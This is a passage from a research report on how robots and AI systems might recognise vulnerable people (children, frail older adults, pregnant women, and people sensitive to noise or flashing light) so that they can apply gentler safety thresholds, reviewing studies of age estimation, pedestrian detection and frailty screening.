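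Hyperacusis is more common among autistic people, but the studies that Danesh and colleagues review report rates ranging from 18% of 199 children and adolescents to 69% of 55 people who filled in questionnaires. Direct measurements are scarce. In *Stapedial reflex threshold predicts individual loudness tolerance*, Ohmura, Ichikawa and colleagues (2018) played recorded voices to 14 autistic and 21 non-autistic adults. The autistic group rated the voices as louder, and a reflex that tightens a small muscle in the ear began at sound levels 7 to 9 dB lower in that group. *Increased perception of loudness in autism* compared 11 autistic children and adolescents with 11 others of the same age and gender. The autistic group had a narrower range between the faintest sound they could hear and one that was too loud. These samples are too small to give a decibel limit for autistic people in general,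 and many autistic people wouldn't need one.

A limit in decibels may also miss part of the problem. The review *Beyond decibels alone* describes an experiment with 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic participants, in which sudden noise and background noise of only about 55 dB were associated with worse attention in the autistic group, while the non-autistic group's attention stayed fairly stable. *Modified cognitive behavioral therapy approach reduces loudness discomfort levels* describes an autistic boy who repeatedly reported discomfort at 25 to 35 dB HL in the test booth but sat through ordinary conversation at over 50 dB elsewhere without apparent distress. A robot that used the threshold in his medical file as its limit would have had to stay almost silent near him.

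### Three flashes a second

People with photosensitive epilepsy can have seizures when they see flashing lights or bold patterns, which make large groups of nerve cells in the visual part of the brain fire at the same time. About one person in 4,000 has the condition, according to *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024). An unknown number of others are at risk but have never had a seizure. In 1997, 685 children went to hospital after a Japanese television cartoon alternated red and blue at 12 flashes a second.

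Web and broadcast rules now share a basic limit of three flashes in any one second. W3C, the consortium that writes the web's technical standards, gives the web limit in *Understanding SC 2.3.1 Three Flashes or Below Threshold (Level A)*, and ITU gives the television limit in *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023). A faster sequence breaks the television rule only if the flashes also fill more than a quarter of the screen and are either saturated red or strong enough. On an ordinary set, a flash is strong enough if the brightness changes by at least 20 candelas per square metre, a tenth of the assumed maximum.

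The limit on flash rate comes from clinical tests in which doctors flashed bright lights at patients while recording their brain activity. At three flashes a second, 3% of the patients had an abnormal response, compared with 11% at five. The limits on brightness and area come from experiments with striped patterns. Researchers usually varied one feature at a time and kept the others at their most provocative. Binnie, Emmett and colleagues combined the results in *Characterizing the Flashing Television Images that Precipitate Seizures* by treating the features as independent. They estimated that if programmes followed the British rules of 2001, only 0.1% of the people who would respond to the worst possible flicker on a 60-inch television would remain at risk.

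By Jordan and Vanderheiden's figures, about 3% of sensitive people are still at risk at the speed limit, 7% at the brightness limit and 39% at the area limit. These multiply to 0.08%, so the 0.1% estimate seems to describe flashes at all three limits at once. But a sequence passes if it respects any one limit, so a broadcaster may flash the whole screen at full brightness three times a second, or flash just under a quarter of it at any speed.

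Among a million viewers, about 250 have photosensitive epilepsy. By the model's figures, roughly none of them would respond to a sequence at all three limits, seven or eight would respond to the full-screen flash, and nearly a hundred would respond to the most provocative quarter-screen flash. These numbers are rough, and an abnormal brain response doesn't always become a seizure, but the numbers suggest the headline figure is too optimistic for the worst content the rules permit. The web rule is stricter about area because people sit closer to computers. At a typical desk, a flash at the web rule's area limit would still affect about 16% of sensitive people, compared with 57% for one filling a quarter of the screen.

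Even so, this is probably the best working example of a single threshold that protects a small minority. It covers people who don't know they are at risk, and nobody has to identify them. Broadcasters can evidently comply with it, since Jordan and Vanderheiden found only 30 breaches in the British regulator's bulletins from 2005 to 2021. In Japan, seizures attributed to television fell after the rules came in, according to *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*.

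W3C's current rule on flashing web content is less strict than the one it replaced, which banned any flashing between 3 and 50 times a second, even of a single pixel. ITU argues that fully protecting the most susceptible viewers would spoil the picture for the majority, and suggests that those few use filters on their own sets. Relying on people to switch off a dangerous flash wouldn't work because, as W3C points out, a seizure could start before they did so.

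### What the flash limit leaves out

Some patients react to as few as two flashes a second, according to *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials*, and doctors have reported rare responses to a single bright flash. ITU warns that flashing for more than five seconds might be a risk even when it complies with its guidelines. The brightness limit is also based on a typical indoor screen, and many phones can be several times brighter.

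The web and broadcast rules don't cover physical objects such as a robot's warning light. In the 2025 case reports, light from flashing pens provoked seizures in two children. According to Epilepsy Action, a British charity, British law limits bicycle lights to between one and four flashes a second but doesn't cover strobes or Christmas lights. A small beacon is probably less dangerous than a screen. Fisher, Acharya and colleagues (2022), in *Visually sensitive seizures*, note that police lights rarely provoke seizures, perhaps because they seldom fill much of the visual field. A beacon at the height of a four-year-old's face would fill more of hers. A robot's designer can avoid most of the risk by making the light blink once a second or not at all, which is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing the robot down.

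### Harsh words have no unit

There is no agreed unit for the emotional harm caused by an insult or a frightening approach, or cut-off above which it counts as an injury, but research gives some idea of who is at greater risk. Adults who remember frequent verbal abuse in childhood have more depression and anxiety than other adults, though it is hard to separate the effects of the abuse from those of other problems at home in studies that rely on memory. An exaggerated startle response is a symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder, so a robot that comes up quickly from behind is likely to frighten someone with that condition more than most people. Danesh and colleagues list post-traumatic stress disorder among the disorders that often accompany hyperacusis, so one person may find both the approach and the chime hard to bear.

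Evidence is scarcest for people in an acute crisis, because researchers can't ethically test how well suicidal volunteers tolerate harsh words.

All this suggests that a designer should be gentler with some people, but not by how much. Halving a child's force limit may be a guess, but a sensor can check whether the robot complies. "Lower the threshold" has no exact meaning for a remark, because there is no quantity to halve. Distress ratings don't solve this. Ohmura's volunteers rated voices from 0 (silent) to 10 (unbearably loud), and the researchers could compare each rating with a known sound level. If they had asked how hurtful the words were, they would have had no physical scale to compare the ratings with.

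A frightening approach is slightly easier to limit, because speed and distance can be measured. A designer can require a robot to stay two metres away or to come no faster than a slow walk. But one person may be calm at a distance that terrifies another. A limit on volume would stop a robot from shouting but not from making a quiet, contemptuous remark.

Designers can still rank some remarks by severity, since most people would agree that a shouted insult is worse than a curt "move, please". They could ban the worst remarks for everyone and ban more for children or people in distress. This rule would be graded in a sense, but it would have no measurable margin. It would also need exceptions, because an AI system has to say something frightening when it tells someone their symptoms may be serious.

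### Expectation and complaint

A given load on a bone does about the same damage whether or not the person saw the robot coming, although a warning may help them avoid the blow or stay upright. Context matters much more for sounds and words. A chime is easier to bear for someone who knows when it will come and can switch it off, and a joke that is fine between friends can be cruel from a stranger. Tolerance therefore differs between people, and one person's tolerance can also change with the situation.

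On the other hand, people can often report this kind of harm at once. The teenager covers his ears or tells the robot to stop, whereas the old man's hip breaks without warning. A robot that falls silent when someone objects needs to know less about that person beforehand. This doesn't work for flashes, which may cause a seizure before the person can object, or for slow hearing loss, which people may not notice for years. Nor does it work for a small child or a frightened adult who can't object. Even for the teenager, the first chime has to be quiet enough not to harm him before he can complain.

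## How well can a machine tell a child from an adult?

The best software can estimate the age of a child of 12 or under from a clear photograph of the face, with an average error of about a year, so it should very rarely mistake a child that young for an adult. But a moving robot seldom gets such a photograph. It must also detect the person first, and detection software is less reliable for children than for adults.

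### From a photograph to an age

Facial age estimation software finds a face in an image, usually crops and straightens it, and passes the pixels to a neural network, which estimates the person's age in years. Developers train the network on photographs of people whose ages they know, adjusting it until its estimates are close to the true ages. The network has to detect signs of age, such as skin texture and the proportions of the face, and ignore lighting, beards, make-up and inherited features like high cheekbones.

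*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) explains how age estimation differs from face recognition. Recognition compares two images to decide whether they show the same person, while an age estimator needs only one image. The operator can delete that image afterwards, although deletion doesn't settle how privacy law treats it.

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average number of years by which the estimates are wrong. For N people with true ages a and estimated ages â,

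MAE = (|â₁ − a₁| + … + |â_N − a_N|) / N.

If the software estimates a 4-year-old girl's age as 6 and a 30-year-old man's as 26, the errors are 2 and 4 years, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is 3. The MAE ignores whether an estimate is too high or too low, which matters in practice. Judging a 17-year-old to be 20 or 14 is an error of 3 years either way, but only the first error would get the person past an age limit of 18. A robot that overestimates a child's age may treat the child as an adult (a miss), and one that underestimates an adult's age may treat the adult as a child (a false alarm).

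Age estimates also vary between images of the same person. Hanaoka and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, tested the software on a one-minute phone video that one of them took of himself. The estimates moved by a few years from frame to frame as he talked, smiled and took off his glasses. The team also tested it on nearly 2,000 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily in the same pose since 2000. The first six algorithms all overestimated his age, often by about five years and for years at a time. A robot with a video camera can average out the variation between frames, but averaging doesn't remove an error that recurs in every frame.

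### A buffer above the legal age

A challenge age is a cut-off set above the legal age to allow for errors in estimating age. British shops often ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove that they are at least 18. Software can apply the same policy by accepting people whose estimated age is 25 or over and sending everyone else for another check. NIST calls a minor who gets through a "false positive", because the software is meant to detect adults. In this report the same error is a miss, because the minor is the vulnerable person.

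A larger buffer reduces misses but adds false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people aged 17 and 1,000 adults spread evenly over the ages 18 to 71 are screened at the error rates that Hanaoka and colleagues measured in 2025 for an algorithm from the company Regula. With a cut-off of 25, the software would accept 24 of the 17-year-olds and send 126 adults for another check. With a cut-off of 28, it would accept only 5 of the 17-year-olds but send 190 adults. The three extra years prevent 19 misses and add 64 false alarms, or between three and four additional adults checked for each additional 17-year-old caught. If adults outnumber 17-year-olds by 20 to 1, that rises to nearly 70 adults.

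More accurate software would hardly reduce these false alarms unless the operator also lowered the cut-off. With a cut-off of 25, even a perfect estimator would challenge everyone aged 18 to 24, which is 130 of the 1,000 adults. Greater accuracy helps because it lets the operator set a cut-off closer to 18.

One of NIST's summary figures understates the miss rate. For the same algorithm and a cut-off of 25, it gives a weighted rate of 0.3%, compared with 2.4% for 17-year-olds. Hanaoka and colleagues say the weights count older teenagers more heavily, as they are more likely to try to get through. But the published totals match their age-by-age results only if 14-year-olds count the most. With the weights they describe, the rate would be nearer 2%.

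### The results of November 2026

Developers can submit new algorithms to NIST's evaluation at any time. The evaluation uses about 11 million photographs from four official sources: visa applications in Mexico, police booking photos, immigration interviews and webcams at US border crossings. According to NIST, the lowest error on the visa photos fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024, when the current programme published its first results. It is now 2.3 years.

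The latest update, from 6 November 2026, covers up to 61 algorithms. *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* (2026), an analysis by the trade news site Biometric Update, gives the lowest error for each age group on about 6.2 million visa photos.

| Age of the person | Lowest mean absolute error (years) | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and under | 0.91 | Rigrai |
| 13 to 17 | 1.45 | Innovatrics |
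| 18 to 64 | 2.6 | ROC |
| 65 and over | 3.0 | Onfido |
| All ages | 2.3 | ROC |

Small children's ages are the easiest to estimate, probably because a face changes so much between the ages of 2 and 6. But no developer's software is the most accurate for every group, and an update can make software worse for children while improving it for others. With the newest algorithm from the company Shufti, the error fell from 10.3 years to 5.9 for people aged 65 and over but rose from 2.9 to 11.9 for children. Since software can't underestimate a six-year-old's age by more than six years, most of that error must be overestimation. A robot that received this update could start treating small children as adults.

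Miss rates vary even more than average errors. With a legal age of 18 and a cut-off of 25, the best algorithm on the border photos accepted 0.2% of underage boys and 0.3% of underage girls, whereas Shufti's accepted 2.9% and 13.8%. Biometric Update found that only one of the 61 algorithms, from the French company Idemia, kept its miss rate below 1% for both sexes, on every type of photo, at both the British and the American drinking ages.

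### Whose age the software gets wrong

The software makes more mistakes with girls and women. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, which covers the September round, found higher miss rates for females in about 86% of comparisons. NIST saw the same pattern in 2014 and said in 2024 that the reasons were unknown.

Accuracy also varies by region of birth, which NIST uses as a rough proxy for ethnicity, comparing people from six regions. With a cut-off of 25, the Regula algorithm from the worked example accepted about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, 2% of those born in Eastern Europe and 0.3% of 17-year-old boys born in East Africa. In the September round, three of the four new algorithms overestimated the ages of teenage girls from West Africa more than those of any other group, by nearly three years in the best case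 and about six in the worst. Comparing only the sexes can hide large errors in these smaller groups. However, all three companies that submitted new versions in November had reduced their average bias across sexes and regions.

If a robot relied on such software, a girl from West Africa would be more likely than other children to lose the protection of a lower threshold. Whether this holds at age four is much less clear, because the interview and border photos, which NIST uses to compare regions, start at age 14, and its photos of younger children all come from visa applications in Mexico. The best published error figures for small children therefore describe only one population.

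Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy*, on the August results, reports that algorithms also tend to judge younger people to be older than they are and older people to be younger. A graded threshold would allow the most force against healthy adults in between, so both errors would tend to raise the limit for people who are more easily injured.

### Faces as a robot sees them

People in NIST's photos had all stopped for a camera, but a robot sees faces at a distance, at an angle and partly hidden. One of NIST's newer measures is therefore useful to the robot's designers, because it shows how the error varies with the number of pixels between the person's eyes. That number indicates how much facial detail an image can hold, and engineers can calculate it for any camera.

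The September results are encouraging for small faces. The error of ROC's latest algorithm stayed between 1.70 and 1.81 years across all six ranges of eye distance. However, NIST ran this test on booking photos of white men aged 18 to 30, who mostly looked straight at the lens. The test shows that the best software can handle lower resolution when the face is adult and well lit, but it doesn't measure the error for a child looking down at a toy.

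A robot in a corridor would often capture a person's face in very few pixels. Suppose its camera is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a 90-degree view, and the girl's eyes are 5 centimetres apart. Near the centre of the image, the number of pixels between her eyes is about 48 divided by her distance in metres, which gives 16 pixels at 3 metres and 38 at 1.25 metres. NIST (2026), in its results for one algorithm, reports averages of 69 pixels for its visa photos and 38 for its border webcam photos. The girl's face would therefore match the webcam average only when she is about 1.25 metres away. If she is running towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second and it is moving towards her at 1 metre per second, they meet half a second later.

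The software may not finish in half a second. In NIST's timings on a single server processor core, the Regula algorithm takes 0.82 seconds per estimate, and some others take more than a second. Smaller models are faster. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* describes one from the Swiss company Privately that takes about 64 milliseconds and is small enough to run on a phone. A camera with a narrower view or more pixels would also work from somewhat farther away, since doubling the pixels across the face at a given distance doubles the range.

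Age is harder to estimate when the head is turned, because a turn of 60 degrees halves the apparent distance between the eyes and hides much of one side of the face. NIST measures the effect of turning, but with videos of only 29 people. Less controlled images generally raise the miss rate. In the September analysis, the less controlled border photos gave higher miss rates than the interview photos in about 80% of comparisons. Glasses raise the age estimate with some algorithms and lower it with others.

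Images of people often don't show a usable face. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, analysed street images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Only 39% were roughly facing the camera, 31% were side-on and 30% had their backs to it. Each eye was hidden in about half of them. The proportions in a corridor will differ, but a robot that overtakes people will mostly see the backs of their heads.

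### Seventeen or eighteen, four or thirty

Developers build age estimators mainly for websites and shops that have to enforce a legal age limit. NIST's main threshold tests reflect this demand by counting how many people aged 14 to 17, or 14 to 20, pass as older. The task is difficult because a 17-year-old may be only a few months from turning 18, and the Regula algorithm's estimates for 17-year-olds were wrong by 2.2 years on average.

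To set limits on contact force, a robot mainly needs to tell a young child from an adult, such as a 4-year-old from a 30-year-old. Confusing 17 with 18 does little harm, because a 17-year-old's body is much closer to an adult's than to a four-year-old's. With a cut-off of 12, a four-year-old is 8 years below the line, nearly 12 times the Regula algorithm's average error of 0.68 years at that age. A 30-year-old is 18 years above it, about 7 times the best average error for adults. These ratios suggest that the best software, given a good view of the face, should rarely confuse the two, but they don't rule out an occasional gross mistake, because we can learn little about rare cases from an average.

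The difficult cases for contact are in between. A robot might estimate an 11-year-old's age as above or below a cut-off of 12. It could instead raise the permitted force gradually with estimated age, so that an error of one year would change the limit only a little. This would need force limits for each age, which nobody has published.

Biometric Update's *New facial age estimation training datasets from Unidata capture kids, teens aging* cites British research that found too few good images of children for training and testing facial age estimation systems, and that the systems struggle with narrow distinctions, such as whether someone is under 13. Unidata responded with a collection of more than 26,000 images of young people, but the youngest are seven.

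### Height, proportions, gait and voice

A robot can measure someone's height with a depth camera or a laser scanner, even from behind. A four-year-old is about a metre tall and few adults are under 1.45 metres, so height alone separates most small children from most adults. Height is a much less reliable guide from about age 11, when a tall girl may already be taller than many women.

Some adults are as short as children. Adults with achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, are typically between 1.2 and 1.35 metres tall, about the height of a child aged seven to nine. A wheelchair user's head is at a similar height. An adult who kneels to tie a shoelace also looks short. When a child sits on her father's shoulders, the two may look like one tall figure.

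Body proportions help in some cases. A four-year-old's head is between a fifth and a sixth of her height, compared with about a seventh or an eighth for an adult. Software that estimates joint positions could therefore tell a small child from a short adult with average proportions. It would do worse with people who have achondroplasia, which shortens the limbs and often enlarges the head, and with wheelchair users, whose legs are bent and partly hidden. Bulky coats also obscure anyone's proportions.

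Gait is a weaker cue. Young children take short, quick steps, but so do some frail adults, and a child's basic walking pattern is largely adult by about age seven. The robot also needs to observe several steps, so it can't use gait to identify a child in a pushchair. Voice can reveal a small child outside the camera's view. A young child's voice usually has a pitch of 250 to 300 hertz, compared with about 200 for a woman and 120 for a man. But some women's voices are as high as a 12-year-old boy's, many people pass a robot without speaking, and in a busy corridor the robot may be unable to match a voice to a person.

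For blunt contact, mistaking a wheelchair user for a child can be useful. In the crash tests described earlier, small children were at particular risk because their heads and chests were level with the machine, and a seated adult's chest is also lower than a standing adult's. A designer could make the robot slow down whenever it detects a head below 1.4 metres, which would cover small children, wheelchair users and very short adults without estimating anyone's age. The rule would miss a tall ten-year-old, but the robot is less likely to hit a child of that height in the face.

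### Guessing age from behaviour

A chat service can't measure its user's height, and the difference between 17 and 18 matters for some of what it says. Some services therefore predict age from how people use their accounts. OpenAI introduced such a model in ChatGPT in January 2026. It uses the account's age, the person's usual active hours, patterns of use over time and the age the person has given. If the prediction is uncertain, the account gets the settings for under-18s, and a wrongly restricted adult can regain full access by sending a selfie to an outside age-checking company. OpenAI did not publish rates of misses or false alarms at launch, so outsiders could not tell how many adults would have to prove their age. If minors are a small share of users, the number could be large even with a good model, as with the robot's false alarms in the office block. Unless the service accepts other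 proof, such as an identity document or an age signal from the person's phone, a 19-year-old must also rely on facial age estimation where it is least reliable, in telling people just over 18 from those just under.

### Children whom the detector misses

Before a robot can estimate anyone's age, it has to find the person in the image, and most published evidence on this comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images. Two people labelled the pedestrians as adults or children, choosing only figures at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing blocking them from view. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults. The table shows the results for four of the eight detectors.

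| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 |

A designer who chose a detector for its smaller gap between child and adult miss rates could make children less safe. MGAN has a smaller gap than YOLOX only because it misses many more adults, and it also misses slightly more children. Faster R-CNN misses far fewer children than either, though it is five times as likely to miss a child as an adult.

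The detectors did worse at night for both groups, missing 63% of children and 38% of adults. The night-time figure for children is based on only about 70 children, and the full study had just 591 among more than 20,000 labelled pedestrians. Still, the gap between children and adults was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that the 24 best detectors in an earlier benchmark all missed children more often than adults, by a factor of 1.4 on average. He suggested that children are harder to detect because they are small and because they run, crouch and bend more than adults. They are also scarce in training images, partly because they are at school for much of the day.

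Size is probably part of the explanation. Most of the children in Li and colleagues' images, like most of the pedestrians the detectors missed, took up a small area, which gives a detector less detail to work with. But they didn't compare children with adults of the same size in the image, so their study doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if size were equal. Brandão had limited his test to fairly close pedestrians to reduce the effect of size, and he still found the gap.

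If size is the main cause, an indoor robot should do better than a car. With the camera assumed above, a metre-tall girl would be 320 pixels tall at 3 metres and still 50 pixels tall at about 19 metres. At close range, however, her body is more likely to be partly hidden by furniture or trolleys, or partly outside the image.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight person detectors, including recent ones. Hiding the hips, knees or ankles reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. The detectors also missed more people who were side-on or had their legs together, as someone standing still often does. A small girl who stands sideways behind a low trolley combines all three difficulties. The study didn't record age, so it doesn't show whether the gap between children and adults has narrowed.

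The same study shows that the miss rate depends heavily on how confident a detector must be before it reports a person. The best detector, a version of Cascade R-CNN, missed 1.2% of pedestrians when it reported every possible person and 10.8% when it reported only those it scored at 0.75 or higher. For a weaker detector, ALFNet, the figures were 7% and 61%. Lowering the required score also makes a detector report more people who aren't there.

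An age estimator can only classify the people a detector finds. If a detector finds 74% of children, as Faster R-CNN did in the street images, and an age estimator then recognises 99% of those as children, the combined system identifies about 73% of children. A perfect age estimator would raise that by less than one percentage point.

These rates are for single images, and Brandão points out that a moving vehicle captures many images of the same pedestrian and usually has laser sensors too. A robot with such sensors may avoid the girl as an obstacle without recognising her as a person. Repeated images help less than they would if the misses were independent, because the dim light or the trolley hiding the girl's legs in one image is usually still there in the next. If the misses were independent, a 26% miss rate for one image would mean a less than 2% chance of missing her in all three of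 three images.

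## Can a machine recognise pregnancy, frailty or sensory sensitivity?

Software can tell frail older people from robust ones moderately well when they walk alone past a well-placed camera. It can detect pregnancy fairly well from a week of smartwatch data, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether a robot's camera can detect it. Sensitivity to noise or light usually has no outward sign until the person reacts.

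### What clinicians mean by frailty

Doctors use the word frailty for a loss of physical reserve that leaves a person less able to cope with an illness, a fall or another strain. The most widely used definition of physical frailty is the Fried phenotype, named after the geriatrician Linda Fried. *The Lausanne cohort Lc65+* lists its five original criteria:

- unintentional loss of more than 10 pounds (4.5 kilograms) in a year
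- grip strength in the lowest fifth for the person's sex and body mass index
- feeling exhausted at least a moderate amount of the time in the past week
- walking speed over 15 feet (4.6 metres) in the slowest fifth for the person's sex and height
- physical activity in the lowest fifth for the person's sex

Someone who meets three or more criteria is frail, and someone who meets one or two is pre-frail. A camera in a corridor can directly observe only one of the criteria, walking speed. Slowness alone makes a person pre-frail, and a person who has lost weight, strength and energy can be frail without being slow.

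None of the criteria measures bone density either. The old man in the corridor could have brittle bones and still walk briskly, and a perfect frailty detector would then classify him as sturdy. Frailty is relevant to robot safety mainly because frail people fall more often and recover less well.

*Comparative evaluation of deep learning models for three-class frailty assessment* puts the prevalence of frailty at 13% to 23% among older adults living in the community, whereas about half of care home residents are frail.

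### Frailty from a walking silhouette

Software can measure an older person's gait from video, but it is harder to infer from that gait whether the person is frail. Burch, Hamkins and colleagues (2026), in *Video-based gait analysis using pose estimation can quantify gait differences*, filmed 68 older adults and compared the software's step times with times marked by hand. At a normal pace, the two sets of times were closely correlated (R² = 0.93).

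McDaniel, Roemmich and colleagues (2026), in *Silhouette-Based Gaitomics for Frailty Assessment in Older Adults*, tested whether software could recognise frailty from the way people walk. Their 66 volunteers, of whom 25 were non-frail, 24 pre-frail and 17 frail, walked back and forth along a 4-metre path. Software reduced each person to a black-and-white outline and calculated 90 features from it, such as how much the left and right halves differed. The researchers then used five machine-learning models to predict each person's group from these features.

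The table gives each model's area under the curve (AUC). For two groups, this is roughly the chance that the model gives a higher frailty score to a random member of the frailer group than to a random member of the other. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect model would score 1.

| Task | Best of five models | Worst of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Frail or non-frail | 0.83 | 0.50 |
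| Frail or pre-frail | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Pre-frail or non-frail | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| All three groups | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The 0.83 figure is uncertain because it averages results from five test groups of eight or nine people each, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between groups. It also leaves out the pre-frail volunteers, although a robot would encounter pre-frail people too.

Sex also complicates the comparison, because women made up 15 of the 17 frail volunteers but only 11 of the 25 non-frail ones. A rule that called every woman frail and every man non-frail would score about 0.72 on these people, better than three of the five models. Software that works from body outlines may therefore be partly detecting sex.

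*The Gait Signature of Frailty* (McDaniel, Pal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, did better on all three groups at once. It adapted neural networks built to identify individuals by their walk. The best versions scored 0.77 to 0.79 with what appear to be the same volunteers, and rarely mistook a clearly frail person for a non-frail one.

The two papers contradict each other on who could take part. The earlier one lists people with Parkinson's disease, stroke or cerebellar ataxia as eligible, but the later one lists them as excluded. Both list as excluded people with dementia, heart failure or pain that made walking unsafe, and anyone who could not walk for five minutes without stopping. A robot in a health centre would meet many people who were excluded.

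Some studies report much higher accuracy. *Frailty Level Classification of the Community Elderly Using Microsoft Kinect-Based Skeleton Pose* gives a median of 97.5% with a depth camera, but its participants performed set exercises that a passing robot can't ask a stranger to do, including standing up from a chair repeatedly for 30 seconds. Standing up from a chair is informative because it needs leg strength, and Shukla, Bassement and colleagues (2020), in *Instrumented Analysis of the Sit-to-Stand Movement for Geriatric Screening*, describe it as a widely used test for frailty and risk of falling.

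### When the robot gives the test

In *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2026) had a wheeled robot called Temi guide 81 older adults through a standard set of tests at a rehabilitation centre in Barcelona. The participants stood with their feet in three positions, walked 4 metres and stood up from a chair five times. An occupational therapist scored the same tests.

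The robot timed the walk accurately, differing from the therapist by 0.18 seconds on average. It was less accurate at classifying people as frail, pre-frail or non-frail. Its agreement with the therapist was 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One reason for the disagreement is that some people's times were close to a cut-off, so a tiny difference in time changed their score.

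The robot was weakest at assessing balance. Twenty of the 81 participants held on to a nearby chair, which the therapist counted as a failure, but the robot did not detect this and moved on to the next test. These misses are serious because someone who needs a chair to stay upright is likely to need gentle treatment from a robot. The robot also raised false alarms because dark trousers and skirts made people's legs harder to locate, so some steady people appeared to wobble.

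The therapist had to step in for 17 participants, mostly to clear up small misunderstandings, but a participant with dementia and another who had recently had a stroke needed dedicated help. All participants had enough physical and cognitive capacity to take part and consent. The system also included a separate camera and a desktop computer, because the Temi robot's own processor couldn't track a person's skeleton in real time.

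### Accelerometers in care homes

Wearable sensors can observe people for much longer. Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Approach for Frailty Detection in Long-Term Care*, used data from an accelerometer that care-home residents in Hong Kong wore for two 5-metre walks and then for several days. The best of five models recognised 22 of the 25 frail residents and correctly passed 22 of the 26 others. (The paper labels these rates the other way round, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.88, but they fit the group sizes only if "non-frail" counts as the positive result.)

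The study enrolled 164 people but lost 82 because they wouldn't wear the device or wore it too little, and another 31 for other reasons. Residents who refuse a sensor or keep taking it off may well differ from those who tolerate it for a week.

Twenty of the 25 frail residents used a cane or walker, compared with 10 of the 26 others. A simple rule that treated everyone with a walking aid as frail, and everyone else as not frail, would have classified 36 of the 51 correctly, as many as the second-best model. A robot's camera can detect a walking frame without anyone having to wear anything.

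Walking speed contributed little to the best model's predictions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that residents may slow down for other reasons, such as fear of falling. The most useful feature was how much a person's stride length varied from one stride to the next.

### Two seconds and one camera

If a robot first sees someone clearly from 4 metres away, and each moves towards the other at 1 metre per second, they meet in two seconds. The person takes about two full strides in that time, too few to measure how much stride length varies. Even someone who just misses full marks on each test takes almost five seconds to complete the 4-metre walk that Civit and colleagues used, and more than eleven seconds to complete five chair stands.

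The camera angles in these studies also differ from a robot's usual view. Civit and colleagues filmed walkers from the side because body tracking worked better from there, but a robot in a corridor mostly sees people from the front or behind. McDaniel and colleagues placed eight cameras around the room and used the best one. Software found the person in 54% to 96% of frames, depending on the camera. The team also cut out the turns by hand and checked every outline.

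Volunteers in a screening study know they are supposed to walk normally, but being tested still changes how they move, according to *State of the Art of Audio- and Video-Based Solutions for AAL* (2022), a review of monitoring technology for older people. People in a corridor slow down to read a sign or because they are carrying a box, and a frail person may hurry to get out of the robot's way. If a model achieves an AUC of 0.83 in a screening study, a robot using a similar model will therefore probably do worse.

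A robot may still be able to notice a walking aid, a wheelchair or a very slow pace in two seconds. A robot that slowed down for these would miss frail people who walk unaided, but its designers could explain and test the rule. A care-home robot could observe the same resident for months and collect something closer to the accelerometer data, but it would first have to identify the resident.

### Recognising pregnancy by sight

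A camera is most likely to recognise pregnancy in its late stages, when the belly shows. A loose coat can hide a pregnancy, and abdominal fat, bloating or a recent birth can look like one. Research on body shape has mostly had aims other than detecting pregnancy. For instance, *Maternal and fetal health status assessment by using machine learning* (2025) describes the use of 3D body scans at 18 to 24 weeks to predict complications in women already known to be pregnant, but doesn't test whether software can distinguish pregnant women from others.

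Gait adds little to a machine's ability to recognise pregnancy, because studies disagree about how it changes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Pregnancy-induced gait alterations*, describe the "waddling gait" that often results as the body's centre of mass moves forward, but call the findings inconsistent. The review *What do we actually know about the biomechanics of pregnancy and labour?* reports that women usually start to walk more slowly, with shorter, wider steps, from the second trimester. One study it covers found that steps had widened by 2.5 centimetres on average by late pregnancy, while another found that women walked faster as pregnancy progressed. Branco, Santos-Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Kinematic Analysis of Gait in the Second and Third Trimesters of Pregnancy*, compared 22 pregnant women with 12 who were not pregnant and found no difference in walking speed or stride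 width.

With the camera assumed for the age estimates, 2.5 centimetres would be about 8 pixels at a distance of 3 metres, so a robot might be able to measure the change. But it would need to know how wide the woman's steps used to be.

### Pregnancy from a watch or a ring

A wearable device has earlier data for comparison. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Apple Watch and iPhone data, including heart rate, step count and walking speed. They combined it with a second model that uses the watch's optical pulse signal, and tested the pair on 430 pregnancies, with 24,225 women under 50 as controls. Given a week of data, the pair distinguished pregnant from non-pregnant weeks with an AUC of 0.92.

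This doesn't mean it was right 92% of the time. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of non-pregnant weeks would catch about 76% of pregnant ones, and one that wrongly flags 1% would catch about 37%. The researchers counted the month after birth as pregnant, so some of the signal may come from recovery and broken sleep.

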